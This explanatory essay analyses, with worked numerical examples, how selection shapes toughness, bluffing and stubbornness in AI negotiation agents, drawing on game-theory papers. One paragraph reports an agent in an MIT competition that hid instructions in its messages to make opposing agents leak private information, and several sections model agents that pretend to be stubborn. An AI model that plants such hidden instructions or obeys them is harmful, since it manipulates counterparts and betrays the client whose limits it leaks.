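The logic behind these results applies well beyond bargaining and doesn't depend on convenient formulas. Heifetz and two other economists, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel, proved in *What to maximize if you must* (2007) that in almost every game and for almost every kind of bias, some amount of the bias earns its owner more real money than having none. Selection by payoffs therefore won't produce a population in which everyone maximises their own payoff.

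A bias affects earnings in two ways:

change in earnings = effect of one's own changed behaviour + effect of the other side's changed behaviour

An unbiased agent is already doing the best it can against its counterpart. Its payoff curve is almost flat near that peak, so a very small bias barely lowers its payoff if the counterpart doesn't react. The counterpart's reaction, however, can have a larger effect on the agent's payoff. That effect could happen to be zero, but the proof shows that a slight change in the game would then make it nonzero.

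The car illustration has the same pattern. With a toughness of only $40, an agent loses the sales in which the surplus is below $40. That is one sale in a hundred, and such a sale would have earned the client $10 on average, so the average cost is 10 cents per negotiation. In the other 99, the client gets $20 more, so the average benefit is $19.80 per negotiation, almost two hundred times the cost.

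Heifetz and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to hired representatives. In almost every strategic situation, a client can gain by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from the client's own, because of how the other side responds. A vendor's negotiation agent that pursues exactly what its client wants is therefore usually not the one that would earn the client the most.

However, the theorem does not establish whether the useful bias is toward toughness or generosity. In some situations, being slightly generous works better than being slightly tough, because the other side responds with something worth more than what was given up. The case for toughness comes from bargaining models such as Heifetz and Segev's. The theorem also requires payoffs that change smoothly with people's choices, which rules out the Nash demand game, where asking for one cent too much can lose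 the whole surplus. The main result also assumes that both sides can see each other's preferences perfectly.

### How many deals would fail?

The illustration's 50% failure rate depends on its assumptions about the surplus and the split, so it is not a forecast. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, shows how much such a number can vary. In his model, two players choose how tough to be, and a player's share of the pie is their own toughness divided by the total. If their toughness levels are x1 and x2, negotiations break down with probability (x1 + x2)/12. Player 1's expected payoff is therefore:

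x1/(x1 + x2) − x1/12

Both players choose a toughness of 3, split the pie evenly when they agree, and fail to agree half the time. Rasmusen's toughness scale is not comparable to t, which is an amount of money, but the trade-off between a larger share and a lower chance of a deal is the same.

He then changes how the risk responds to toughness, so that it is low at first and rises steeply later. The players still split evenly when they agree, but they fail to agree a third of the time in one version and about 17% of the time in another. With a steep enough rise, breakdowns almost vanish, because each player stops just short of the point where being tougher would sharply increase the risk.

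Toughness can therefore do a lot of harm even when the two sides split the gains evenly. In both Rasmusen's model and the illustration, the sides are equally tough, so neither gets a better share, but some deals never happen. A client who looks only at the prices of completed sales wouldn't see that loss.

### Better bargains and more fights

Political scientists have applied the same approach to war. In Little and Zeitzoff's *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017), two sides can reach a bargain or fight. Their attitudes to conflict may not be the ones that would get them the most resources, but those who end up with more resources reproduce more. Actors who are "irrationally" tough get better bargains but also get into more wasteful conflicts. Little and Zeitzoff find that evolution produces such biases, which inevitably lead to conflict.

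The illustration has a milder version of this result. Two unbiased agents would complete every worthwhile deal, so all the breakdowns in the illustration come from the toughness that selection produced. They continue after the market has settled. A client who switched to an unbiased agent to avoid them would complete more deals but earn less money.

Selection may produce tougher agents when there are few competitors. Konrad and Morath's *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) considers small groups, such as the countries in one region, that can either accept a peaceful division or start a violent conflict. Evolution leads them to reject some peaceful divisions that players who maximised their own payoffs would accept. In a small group, an actor can get ahead by making a rival poorer, even at some cost to itself, because the rival is a large part of the competition. In a market with thousands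 of clients, however, a car buyer whose agent harms one seller gains almost no advantage over everyone else.

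## What changes when the other side cannot tell which agent it faces?

Toughness earned money in the previous section only because the counterpart responded to it. A toughness of $1,000 raised the seller's average earnings from $1,000 to $1,313 per negotiation when the buyer's agent was unbiased and could see that toughness.

Suppose instead that the buyer's agent can't tell that the seller's agent is tough. It works out the seller's real minimum, perhaps from what a dealer would pay for the car, and offers to split the real surplus evenly. The tough agent rejects any offer that gives its client less than $1,000. The surplus is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $4,000, so half of the sales now fail. In the other half, the client gets $1,500 on average. The average across all negotiations is therefore $750, a quarter less than an unbiased agent would have earned.

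If the buyer's agent can tell that it faces a tough agent with probability p, the tough agent earns $1,313p + $750(1 − p) on average. This is more than $1,000 only if p is above about 0.44.

Toughness generally loses money when the other side cannot detect it. An unbiased agent already makes its best reply to the counterpart, so a tough agent can at best do as well as an unbiased one unless the counterpart reacts to its toughness.

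### Selection among agents that look alike

Ely and Yilankaya's *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (2001) studies a population whose members meet in random pairs and act on preferences that may differ from what earns them the most. When members can't see each other's preferences and selection works on real earnings, the population's overall behaviour must be a Nash equilibrium in real payoffs. An agent whose bias keeps costing its client money will therefore lose users. Ok and Vega-Redondo similarly found that same year that selection favours hidden preferences that match real payoffs. As Herold and Kuzmics noted in 2009, this conclusion applies to large populations whose members meet at random, so it doesn't cover small groups like Konrad and Morath's.

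Strategic delegation fails when the instructions are secret, for the same reason Schelling's bet did. Suppose a client privately tells its agent to refuse any price that leaves the client less than half of the surplus. The supplier doesn't know this, so it makes the offer it would have made anyway. If that offer gives the client half or more, the instruction makes no difference, and if it gives less, the client loses a profitable deal.

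### How often must the counterpart know?

In the ultimatum game, the counterpart proposes how to divide a pie, and the agent accepts or rejects the proposal. The counterpart offers 0.5 of the pie to an agent that it knows will refuse anything less, and 0.2 to any other agent, including one it can't identify.

An agent that refuses less than half gets 0.5 if the counterpart recognises it, which happens with probability p, and nothing otherwise, so it averages 0.5p. An agent that accepts anything gets the ordinary offer of 0.2. Refusing therefore does better only if p is above 0.4. If the ordinary offer were 0.3, p would have to be above 0.6, because refusing would mean giving up a better deal.

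Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment*, use this logic to explain why people reject unfair offers even when doing so leaves them worse off. A person who is certain to reject a bad offer can get a better one, provided that the proposer knows this. But they also note that once committed types are established, someone who only seems committed can do even better. The last column of this table adds such an agent, where p is the probability that the counterpart believes it is committed.

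| p | Refuses less than half | Accepts anything | Accepts anything but pretends to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The pretender gets 0.5 when the act works and 0.2 when it doesn't, so it does better than the real refuser unless p is 1. But the act loses its value if too many agents use it. A counterpart that offers half keeps 0.5 for certain. If it offers 0.2 instead, it keeps 0.8 when the agent is pretending, but a real refuser rejects the offer and both sides get nothing. The low offer is better for the counterpart once fewer than 37.5% of the agents that look committed really are.

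Akdeniz and van Veelen set the problem of credibility aside. They reason that evolution must have found some way to make a commitment to reject unfair offers believable, because experiments show that people do reject them. Vendors can't rely on that solution, because a program can produce indignant messages whether or not it will walk away.

A counterpart might know that refusers are common without knowing which agents they are. In the example, it would offer half to everyone if more than 37.5% of agents were refusers. Agents that would have accepted 0.2 then also get 0.5, so refusers earn no more than these agents, and earn less whenever a counterpart makes a low offer by mistake. Refusing is then a public good, as it was for Ellingsen's half-demanders. This helps explain why, in Poulsen's *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003), selection eliminates all tough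 behaviour in the ultimatum game unless the proposer directly observes the responder's commitment to rejecting low offers.

### Hidden toughness in the demand game

Poulsen got the opposite result for a two-stage version of the Nash demand game. Tough behaviour survives there, and almost all of the surplus may go to waste.

The ordinary one-stage demand game is enough to show how toughness can survive when nobody can see it. An agent that asks for more gets more from any counterpart whose own demand leaves room for it. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, a hidden willingness to refuse low offers gains an agent nothing, and loses it money when a low offer arrives.

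Suppose that p is zero and every agent demands either 0.6 or 0.4. An agent that demands 0.4 always gets a deal, so it earns 0.4. An agent that demands 0.6 gets a deal only with a 0.4 agent. The two types earn the same when two thirds of agents demand 0.4, because 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. One meeting in nine is then between two 0.6 agents and ends without a deal. When two 0.4 agents meet, a fifth of the pie goes unclaimed.

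An agent that demands half can't enter this market because it reaches a deal only with the modest agents, and so averages 0.33. More value is lost when demands are more extreme. If agents demand either 0.9 or 0.1, the market settles where eight in nine agents demand 0.9. About 79% of meetings then end without a deal, and every agent averages 0.1.

These mixes are Nash equilibria, so they are consistent with Ely and Yilankaya's result. When agents' types are hidden, toughness can no longer work by changing the other side's mind, but a population can still be stuck with incompatible demands.

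Demands stop escalating when agents cannot tell which opponent they face. In the earlier market with two types, a newcomer that demanded 0.9 did very well because flexible agents recognised it and gave way. In the market where agents demand 0.6 or 0.4, no opponent leaves the same newcomer 0.9, so it earns nothing.

### When the counterpart sometimes knows

A real counterpart will usually know something about the agent it meets, but not everything. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models players who observe each other's preferences always, never, or with some probability in between. A stable outcome has to be efficient if players always observe preferences, but if they never do, it only has to be a Nash equilibrium. In that second case, every strict equilibrium (one in which anyone who switches becomes worse off) is stable, even if it is inefficient.

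The efficient outcome under full observability is surprising, because agents in the toughness models also saw each other perfectly and still lost half their deals. The difference seems to be which new agents can enter. In the toughness models, agents applied a single level of toughness to everyone, so they couldn't treat their own copies differently. Suppose every agent has a toughness of $1,000 and earns $750 per negotiation, and a vendor introduces one that is just as tough with the existing agents but less tough with copies of itself. The new agent earns $750 against the others and $1,000 against its copies, so it gains users, and fewer deals fail as it spreads.

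Dekel and colleagues find that their conclusions about outcomes in which players don't randomise mostly survive small changes in observability. One notable exception is that an inefficient strict equilibrium that is stable when p is zero may become unstable at any p above zero. This could happen with agents that cooperate with their own kind. If two copies recognise each other in one meeting in a hundred, and otherwise behave like everyone else, they gain a little in that meeting and lose nothing in the rest.

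*A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that this depends on how informative the signal is when players receive it. In the exception, players rarely learn anything about their opponent, but when they do, the information is complete and accurate. If the signal is almost uninformative instead, every strict equilibrium remains stable, no matter how often players receive it. By this logic, a reliable certificate that only 1% of agents carried could unsettle a wasteful market, but a writing style very slightly more common among tough agents would not, even if every counterpart noticed it.

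### Pretending to be stubborn

A flexible agent can also bluff by acting stubborn when the other side can't tell which kind of agent it faces. Salespeople do this when they claim they can't give a discount without asking a manager, who is unlikely to agree. The standard model of such bluffing is by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul (2000).

Suppose one agent in ten will never accept less than 0.6 of the pie. The others are rational, meaning that they will concede if doing so leaves them better off. A rational agent that asked for less would reveal that it was rational, and its counterpart could then hold out for the larger share. So the rational agents demand 0.6 too. The two demands add up to 1.2, and each side waits for the other to give in, which economists call a war of attrition.

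Let each day of delay reduce the value of a deal by 1%. The waiting then works like this:

- An agent that concedes today gets 0.4. Waiting another day costs it 1% of that, or 0.004.
- If the other side concedes during that day, the agent gets 0.6 instead of 0.4, a gain of 0.2.
- Waiting is worth exactly what it costs if the other side concedes with a probability of 0.004/0.2, which is 2% a day.

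In equilibrium, each side concedes at roughly this rate. If concessions were less likely, waiting for one would not be worthwhile, and if they were more likely, neither side would want to concede first. The longer the other side holds out, the more likely it is to be truly stubborn. After about 115 days, every rational agent has conceded, and only pairs of truly stubborn agents are still deadlocked.

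A rational agent averages 0.4, because it can get that much by conceding immediately and no plan for waiting does better on average. That is a fifth less than the 0.5 each agent would get if the two split the pie evenly on the first day.

Lowering the cost of delay doesn't help. If a day's delay costs 0.1% instead of 1%, the daily chance of a concession falls to 0.2%, and a rational agent may hold out for up to 1,150 days. Each day does a tenth of the damage, but the standoff lasts ten times as long, so rational agents still average 0.4. Software that can wait at almost no cost to its client would have the same problem, unless a deadline or an alternative deal cut the standoff short.

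Truly stubborn agents average 0.387 in this example, slightly less than the rational agents that copy them, because they hold out for ever against each other. If only one agent in a hundred is truly stubborn, the gap shrinks to 0.0004. *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) describes a result by Abreu and Sethi (2003) in which a gap like this matters. Selection doesn't remove stubborn types if rational players bear some cost, however low, to carry out their strategy, and if the initial population includes stubborn types whose demands are compatible, such as 0.6 and 0.4. A software agent that reads every message and works out a reply probably costs more to run than one that repeats a price, so the cost condition is easy to meet.

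### Do people imitate stubborn bargainers?

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2008) tested Abreu and Gul's model in a laboratory. Two players each demanded a share of a pie. If their demands were incompatible, the pie lost value over time until one player conceded. In some sessions, players could also face computer players that never gave up a fixed demand.

Some people copied the computer's demand, as the theory predicts. Others asked for exactly the share it left, so they agreed with it immediately. But people made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than the theory predicts. Embrey and colleagues suspected that players were unsure which stubborn demands to expect from one another. In a second set of sessions, the researchers made sure that everyone knew, and behaviour came closer to the theory, although delays were still longer than predicted.

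Heggedal and colleagues added an option to end the talks. Their players took turns making offers over a pie that shrank by 10% each round, and some met robots that insisted on 70%. In half of the main treatments, either player could use the option, which gave each of them a third of the pie. A third is more than the 30% that a robot leaves, so a rational player should walk away from a robot and from anyone who imitates one. Pretending to be a robot should therefore be pointless, as Compte and Jehiel predicted in their 2002 version of the theory.

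The option to leave sharply reduced imitation and delay when robots were present, but it didn't increase total gains. People left more often than the theory predicts, apparently because some preferred a smaller payoff to a deal they considered unfair.

Without robots, the option to leave had no effect on imitation. Heggedal and colleagues conclude that people mainly imitate stubbornness when they share a belief about what a stubborn player demands. In a market for negotiation agents, a popular product with a well-known demand could create that belief. Rival agents could then try to pass for that product by making the same demand.

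### Counterparts that avoid or punish stubborn agents

Recognition helps stubborn agents most when the counterpart has few alternatives, and in the cases so far it had none. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that the ability to choose partners works against stubborn responders in the ultimatum game, since proposers prefer responders who reject less. In the earlier example, a supplier keeps 0.8 of the pie if it deals with an agent that accepts 0.2, but only 0.5 if it deals with a known refuser. If suppliers always recognise a refuser and can choose someone else in 70% of cases, the refuser averages 0.15, less than the 0.2 it would get by accepting anything.

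Counterparts can also punish an agent for what it is. An earlier version of Herold and Kuzmics's 2009 paper on how preferences evolve when everyone can observe them was subtitled "Almost anything is stable". To see how so many outcomes could last, suppose that all the existing agents split the pie evenly with each other but refuse any deal with a product known for demanding 90%. That product earns nothing from them and can't spread. While it is rare, the existing agents lose almost nothing by refusing to deal with it.

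The same threat can protect a wasteful market. If every agent has a toughness of $1,000 and refuses to deal with any recognisable newcomer, the agent that cooperates with its own copies can't enter either. It would do well in its few meetings with copies and get nothing in the rest. Making agents identifiable could therefore lead to an efficient market or a wasteful one, depending on how existing agents treat the types they recognise.

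### What could an AI counterpart observe?

A supplier's agent could often learn which vendor built the agent on the other side. Knowing the vendor is useful if its agents all bargain in a similar way. There is some evidence that they do, since Liang and Xu found that a language model's maker was a good predictor of how much of the surplus the model captured. Knowing the vendor is much less useful if each client can set the agent's toughness, because the same vendor can then supply both soft and very tough agents.

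A record of the agent's past negotiations would be more informative, but only if it included those that ended without a deal. The counterpart needs to know what the agent did when someone made it a poor but acceptable offer. Even a complete record becomes unreliable when the vendor updates the software or the client changes the agent's instructions.

Vendors could also publish their agents' instructions. A counterpart might read that an agent never accepts less than half of the surplus, but it would still have to trust that the agent is running on those instructions, that it follows them, and that the client hasn't privately added an exception.

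Some counterparts may try to extract the information they lack. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* describes a negotiation competition at MIT in which one of the most effective agents put hidden instructions in its messages to make opponents reveal private information. An agent that reveals its client's real limit can no longer benefit from pretending to have a better one. But if its instructions really do forbid it to concede, leaking them could make its refusal more believable.

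A signed mandate would convey such information in a more orderly way. IT之家's *Anthropic 与律所商讨 AI 代理谈判规则*, dated 18 October 2026, summarises Financial Times reporting that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. A person close to the company said it had explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares the document to a power of attorney and adds that Anthropic declined to comment. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* describes the document as digitally signed. It isn't clear from these accounts whether the counterpart would see the document.

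If the counterpart could see and verify the mandate, it would have good reasons to trust the agent more. It could check that the agent represents the client, has the authority to agree to a price, and has rules that forbid certain tricks. Akdeniz and van Veelen give an example in which a believable promise helps both sides. One player has €3 and can send it to a second player, and the money doubles to €6 if sent. If the second player can commit to returning €4, the first gains €1 and the second gains €2. Without that commitment, the first player expects to get nothing back and keeps the money.

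But the same document could make a refusal to concede more believable. Suppose the buyer in the used-car sale, whose real limit is $10,000, signs a mandate that forbids the agent to pay more than $8,500, a toughness of $1,500. If the seller's agent can't verify the limit, it can treat $8,500 as an opening position. If it can verify the limit and has no other buyer, it has to choose between no sale and a price at most $500 above the seller's minimum. The mandate makes the refusal believable, as Schelling's bet did, but doesn't require the buyer to find someone to bet with.

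Clients would also have a reason to write tough limits into any mandate the other side can read, because a buyer who reveals a real limit of $10,000 invites the seller to ask for $10,000. A mandate that kept price limits private but proved the agent's identity, authority and rules of conduct would avoid this problem and still provide much of the trust.

A signed limit is a weaker commitment if the client can easily change it, as with any agent that a person can overrule. Anthropic is considering how often agents should consult their users during a negotiation, according to Realtid. Frequent consultation would make a signed limit less useful as a commitment.

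If nobody can change either side's mandate in time, the result can be the same as with Schelling's binding letters. A seller who has signed a minimum of $9,500 and a buyer who has signed a maximum of $8,500 will lose the sale, even though each agent can verify that the other has no authority to go beyond its limit.

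## How does the cost of a failed deal change the prediction?

Two agents with incompatible signed limits lose the sale, and may lose more. The buyer might have paid a mechanic to inspect the car, or might have to keep renting a car for another week. The earlier examples set this extra loss, the disagreement cost c, at zero.

### The stubborn share when breakdowns are expensive

In the market with two types, a stubborn agent takes a share a of a pie of 1 from a flexible agent, and two flexible agents get half each. Suppose that two stubborn agents now lose c each when they meet. If x is the share of agents that are stubborn, average earnings are:

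stubborn: a × (1 − x) − c × x

flexible: 1/2 × (1 − x) + (1 − a) × x

The two types earn the same, and the market settles, when:

x = (a − 1/2) / (1/2 + c)

The numerator is what an agent gains by being stubborn with a flexible agent instead of splitting evenly. The denominator is that gain plus what an agent loses by being stubborn with another stubborn agent, which is the 1 − a it could have accepted plus the cost c of the failed deal.

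If stubborn agents demand 0.7, the results are:

| Cost of a breakdown to each side (c) | Share of agents that are stubborn | Meetings that break down | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4% | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.48 |
| 3.5 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.49 |

Clients earn more when failed deals cost more. Each failed deal loses them more money, but so many clients leave stubborn agents that total losses fall. A service that reduced the cost of failed deals for everyone could therefore leave clients poorer once the market had adjusted.

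Some stubborn agents survive however high the cost of a failed deal, c, because a rare stubborn agent almost never meets another one. As before, they earn less as they spread because fewer counterparts give way, and their earnings fall faster when c is higher. With c at 0.5, the first stubborn agent earns 0.70 while flexible agents earn 0.50. When 10% of agents are stubborn, stubborn agents earn 0.58 and flexible agents earn 0.48. At 30%, they earn 0.34 and 0.44 respectively.

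This is a version of the Hawk-Dove game. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) uses the same example, in which a buyer and a seller each insist on a better price or accept a worse one to close the deal. If a stubborn agent took the whole pie, the formula would reduce to the V/C used in biology, with C equal to 1 + 2c.

The prediction is harder to make when agents can bluff. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) models bargainers who may be rational or stubborn, and lets the stubborn ones choose their opening demand. When a bargainer is likely to face a stubborn opponent, the two sides either agree immediately or wait a long time.

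### Toughness can disappear completely

In the toughness model, the surplus in a car sale is anywhere from $0 to $4,000, and a negotiation breaks down with probability t1 + t2. Adding the cost of breakdowns gives:

earnings = (1 − t1 − t2) × (1 + 3t1 − t2) / 4 − c × (t1 + t2)

When each side's toughness, t, is its best reply to the other's, both choose t = 1/4 − c/2, where c is the cost of a failed deal and both t and c are fractions of the largest possible surplus. Toughness falls to zero at c = 1/2, or $2,000. The calculation assumes that only the clients bear this cost and that their agents ignore it when deciding whether to walk away.

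| Cost of a breakdown to each side | Toughness of each agent | Negotiations that break down | Average earnings per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000 | 50% | $750 |
| $500 | $750 | 38% | $672 |
| $1,000 | $500 | 25% | $688 |
| $1,500 | $250 | 13% | $797 |
| $2,000 | $0 | 0% | $1,000 |

Toughness can reach zero because a tough agent fails to close some sales even with an unbiased counterpart, so failed deals reduce its payoff however rare other tough agents are. In the two-type market, a stubborn agent closes every deal with a flexible agent, so it loses nothing to failed deals while stubborn agents are rare.

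The last column also differs from the two-type market in that a moderate breakdown cost makes clients worse off. Toughness falls too slowly to make up for the more expensive breakdowns. Clients do better than with free breakdowns only if each breakdown costs more than about $1,333.

Both models assume that the counterpart recognises the agent. If the counterpart often doesn't, a high c hurts a stubborn agent even more. In the earlier ultimatum example, refusing offers below half was worthwhile only if the counterpart recognised the agent more than 40% of the time. If each failure also costs the agent's client 0.5, that threshold rises to 70%.

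### Overconfidence in contests

A bias can also spread when nobody else can see it, if conflict does little harm compared with the value of the prize. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2009) modelled two individuals who can each claim a resource. Each claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger than its rival, but it misjudges the rival's strength and may also overrate or underrate its own.

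- If neither claims the resource, neither gets anything.
- If only one claims it, that individual gets it for free.
- If both claim it, both pay the cost of a conflict, and the stronger one gets the resource.

In the simplest version, every misjudgement of a rival is the same size. If the prize is worth more than 1.5 times the cost of conflict, the only stable population is one where everybody is overconfident. If the prize is worth between a third and 1.5 times the cost, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and unbiased ones can also be stable if misjudgements are small enough. If it is worth less than a third of the cost, a purely underconfident population is stable.

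Johnson and Fowler also simulated errors of varying size, which is more realistic. Overconfidence then won whenever the prize was worth more than about 0.7 times the cost of a conflict to each side, so it could win even when the prize was worth less than that cost. Below that ratio, underconfidence won. Unbiased individuals were stable only exactly at the threshold.

Overconfidence helps in this model because some stronger rivals are cautious and don't make a claim. Rivals don't have to know about the bias for it to help, just as nobody had to recognise the agents that demanded 0.6 in the market with hidden types.

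However, the winner of a conflict in this model keeps the prize, while nobody gets the $2,000 surplus from a failed car sale. The model's thresholds therefore don't apply directly to sales, where conflict would probably have to cost less for overconfidence to survive. The model better fits a disputed refund that goes to court, because the court awards the money to one side. Rules that make the loser pay most of the legal fees could encourage overconfidence in such disputes. When Johnson and Fowler cut the winner's cost to a fifth of the loser's, the prize had to be worth only 0.45 times the loser's cost for overconfidence to survive.

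### When there are few competitors

In small groups, selection can favour harming a rival even when this lowers one's own payoff, in bargaining as well as in war. *Bargaining with incomplete information* (Konrad and Morath, 2016) studies take-it-or-leave-it offers in small populations. Responders reject some offers that are better than what they can get without a deal. Proposers may make more attractive offers as a result, but trade is still less likely than between players who only maximise their own payoffs.

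The companion paper on conflict, *Evolutionary determinants of war*, gives a formula for how the number of players matters. Two equally strong rivals who maximise their own payoffs each expect to get a quarter of the prize from a fight, after their costs. Each would therefore accept any peaceful share above a quarter. With n players in the population, selection raises this minimum to:

1/4 × n / (n − 1)

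That is a half with two players, a third with four, and 0.28 with ten.

The same reasoning applies to an ordinary offer to divide a pie of 1, where each side loses c if the offer is refused. An agent that cares about its client's position relative to the average of the other n − 1 clients accepts any share of at least (1 − c(n − 2))/n. With five clients, this minimum is 0.20 if c is 0 and 0.05 if c is 0.25. With two clients it is always a half, because both sides lose the same amount from a refusal and neither gets ahead.

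This applies only if the counterpart is also a competitor. A handful of banks that trade with one another through agents might meet this condition, if clients and managers rank the banks by results. A supermarket usually compares its purchasing costs with those of other supermarkets, so making a supplier poorer doesn't improve the supermarket's ranking.

### What does a breakdown cost a software agent?

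A person may lose a weekend haggling with six car dealers, but an agent can contact all six at once for little more than the cost of computing. The consumer services CarEdge and CarDeal GPT don't charge the client extra when a dealer says no, so their fees don't discourage failure either.

The costs of a failed deal that arise outside the software are harder to remove. A negotiation that fails close to a deadline can leave a shop with empty shelves, and a client may be unable to replace a supplier that makes a unique part. Lawyers and inspectors charge for their time whether or not the deal goes through. A partner who leaves angry may refuse to deal with the client next year.

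Delay can be expensive even when the two sides eventually agree. Liang and Xu therefore measure both how much of the possible surplus their supply-chain agents realise and how much remains after accounting for delay. Their theoretical benchmark is a pair of rational agents that agree within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both.

Simulated negotiations often leave out much of this. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiation agents, the simulated counterpart can walk away only after half of the rounds have passed, and only if the current offer is worse for it than no deal. It becomes more likely to leave as the offer gets worse and the final round gets closer. An agent that demands 95% of the surplus never triggers this rule, because the remaining 5% is better for the counterpart than no deal. A real counterpart might not stay for so little. *PieArena* (2026), which ranks language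 models in negotiation scenarios, notes that someone who is indifferent between a deal and leaving may sensibly leave because of the risk, the effort or their reputation.

### Whose alternative is it?

Whether a good alternative to the deal favours stubbornness depends on which side has it. If the agent's own client has one, a breakdown does little harm, so the agent can be stubborn at little risk. If the counterpart has one, it can leave instead of giving way, and the stubborn agent gets nothing from it.

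In many markets, both sides have alternatives. Suppose that each side can get w elsewhere if a negotiation fails. This works like a negative c, so the share of stubborn agents becomes (a − 1/2)/(1/2 − w). When stubborn agents demand 0.7, better alternatives at first help them:

| Value of each side's alternative (w) | Share of agents that are stubborn |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 67% |
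| just under 0.3 | nearly 100% |
| between 0.3 and 0.5 | 0% |

The collapse comes at 0.3 because a stubborn agent gives its counterpart only 0.3. Above that point, even a flexible agent prefers no deal to a deal with a stubborn one, so stubborn agents never make a deal, while flexible agents still get half from each other.

A good enough alternative also makes it pointless to pretend to be stubborn, as in the earlier experiment with robots. Compte and Jehiel (2002) prove in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* that rational players then reveal that they are rational as soon as possible. A similar result holds if only one side can leave, or if the alternative becomes available later.

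In that experiment, by Heggedal and colleagues, the option to leave reduced the share of people's opening demands that matched the robots' 70%, which fell from 45% to 13%. It also cut the average delay between human players from 1.6 rounds to 0.3. But human players still lost 11% of the pie on average, and more than four fifths of that loss came from people leaving.

Having an alternative to a deal doesn't always help a negotiator. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* describes a seller who can end the talks and sell on the open market. Buyers who value the good less would normally show this by delaying their response, but the seller's option limits how well delay can signal it. As a result, buyers who value the good more can't always accept an offer immediately, and the seller ends up worse off.

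It is also unclear whether language models respond sensibly to a lack of alternatives. A buyer with nowhere else to go should be keener to reach a deal. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) compared five models as buyers of a single product, with and without a monopoly seller. The monopoly reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal for four of the five models. GPT-4o's rate, for example, fell from 86% to 79%. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose rate rose from 74% to 80%. These models are old by 2026 standards, and the seller was also a language model, which may have bargained harder when it had a monopoly.

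### A car, a supplier and a salary

In the used-car sale, both sides can often try someone else. Suppose a stubborn seller takes 70% of the $2,000 surplus, which costs the buyer $400 compared with an even split. If 40% of sellers are stubborn, the buyer needs an average of 1.67 further attempts to find a flexible one. Leaving is worthwhile if each attempt costs less than $240, which should be easy for an agent that sends messages automatically. If 90% of sellers are stubborn, the average rises to ten attempts, and each must cost less than $40. Cheap retries protect buyers best while stubborn sellers are uncommon, and they don't help much with a rare car.

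A relationship with a supplier can be worth more than the contract being negotiated. Suppose a breakdown also ends the chance of four later contracts of the same size, each worth half a pie to each side. Then c is 2. If stubborn agents demand 0.7 of the pie, the formula gives a stubborn share of only 8%, and fewer than 1% of meetings break down.

A high c also lets a stubborn agent demand more than the entire pie. If a breakdown would cost a flexible agent's client 2, the agent does better to accept terms that cost the client 1. In a similar problem, which economists call hold-up, one side invests in a relationship and the other uses that investment to demand better terms.

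*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) includes a scenario of this kind. A film studio's purchasing agent can build docks for a tracking system into the studio's walls before it negotiates with the seller. Spending $30,000 on the docks raises the value of the deal from $80,000 to $167,500, but the studio can't recover the money if there is no deal. In one version, the seller's program then sets a take-it-or-leave-it price. If the price is $167,000, the studio loses $29,500 overall by accepting and $30,000 by refusing, so it does better to accept. A studio that expects this will not build the docks, although they would have created $57,500 of additional surplus. That loss wouldn't be counted as a breakdown, because no negotiation would have failed.

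In salary negotiations, a failed deal often hurts one side more than the other. An applicant who loses the offer may face months of searching, while the employer may be able to call the runner-up the same afternoon. Suppose a breakdown leaves the applicant 0.5 worse off and the employer no worse off, and stubborn agents on either side demand 0.7. Applicants gain from using a stubborn agent only while fewer than 20% of employers' agents are stubborn. Employers gain from one while fewer than 40% of applicants' agents are. If both sides start with equally few stubborn agents, the stubborn share of employers' agents reaches 20% before the applicants' share reaches 40%. Applicants then switch to flexible agents, which makes stubbornness even more profitable for employers.

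If clients on each side keep switching to whatever earns more, employers in this market end up with only stubborn agents and applicants with only flexible ones. No talks break down, but employers take 70% of the surplus every time. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* shows that a mix of the two types can also be stable when people judge each option by a few trials. The advantage can also shift to applicants. A specialist with three other offers loses little if the talks fail, while an employer who needs that specialist to finish a project may lose a great deal.

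## Do clients who choose by results reward stubbornness?

The models so far move clients to whichever agent earns more, without explaining how clients find out which one does. Some clients might predict that the other side will give way to a tough agent, while others might only compare agents' records. Those who predict will favour tough agents under fairly narrow conditions. Those who compare records may favour tough agents even after toughness is no longer profitable, because many records leave out failed deals.

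### Hiring someone with different aims

The best-known model of strategic delegation is about firms, not negotiations. Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) models two owners who care only about profit but can also reward their managers for sales. The owners choose the rewards first, then the managers learn each other's rewards and decide how much to produce.

A manager with a sales bonus produces more, because the bonus makes each unit seem cheaper than it is. The rival's manager sees this coming and cuts back. The following numbers come from putting an example into their formulas. Each unit costs $10 to make, the price is $40 minus the two firms' total output, and the sales bonus makes a manager act as if a unit cost $4. Each owner's profit is then:

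| | Rival rewards only profit | Rival also rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| Owner rewards only profit | $100 | $64 |
| Owner also rewards sales | $112 | $72 |

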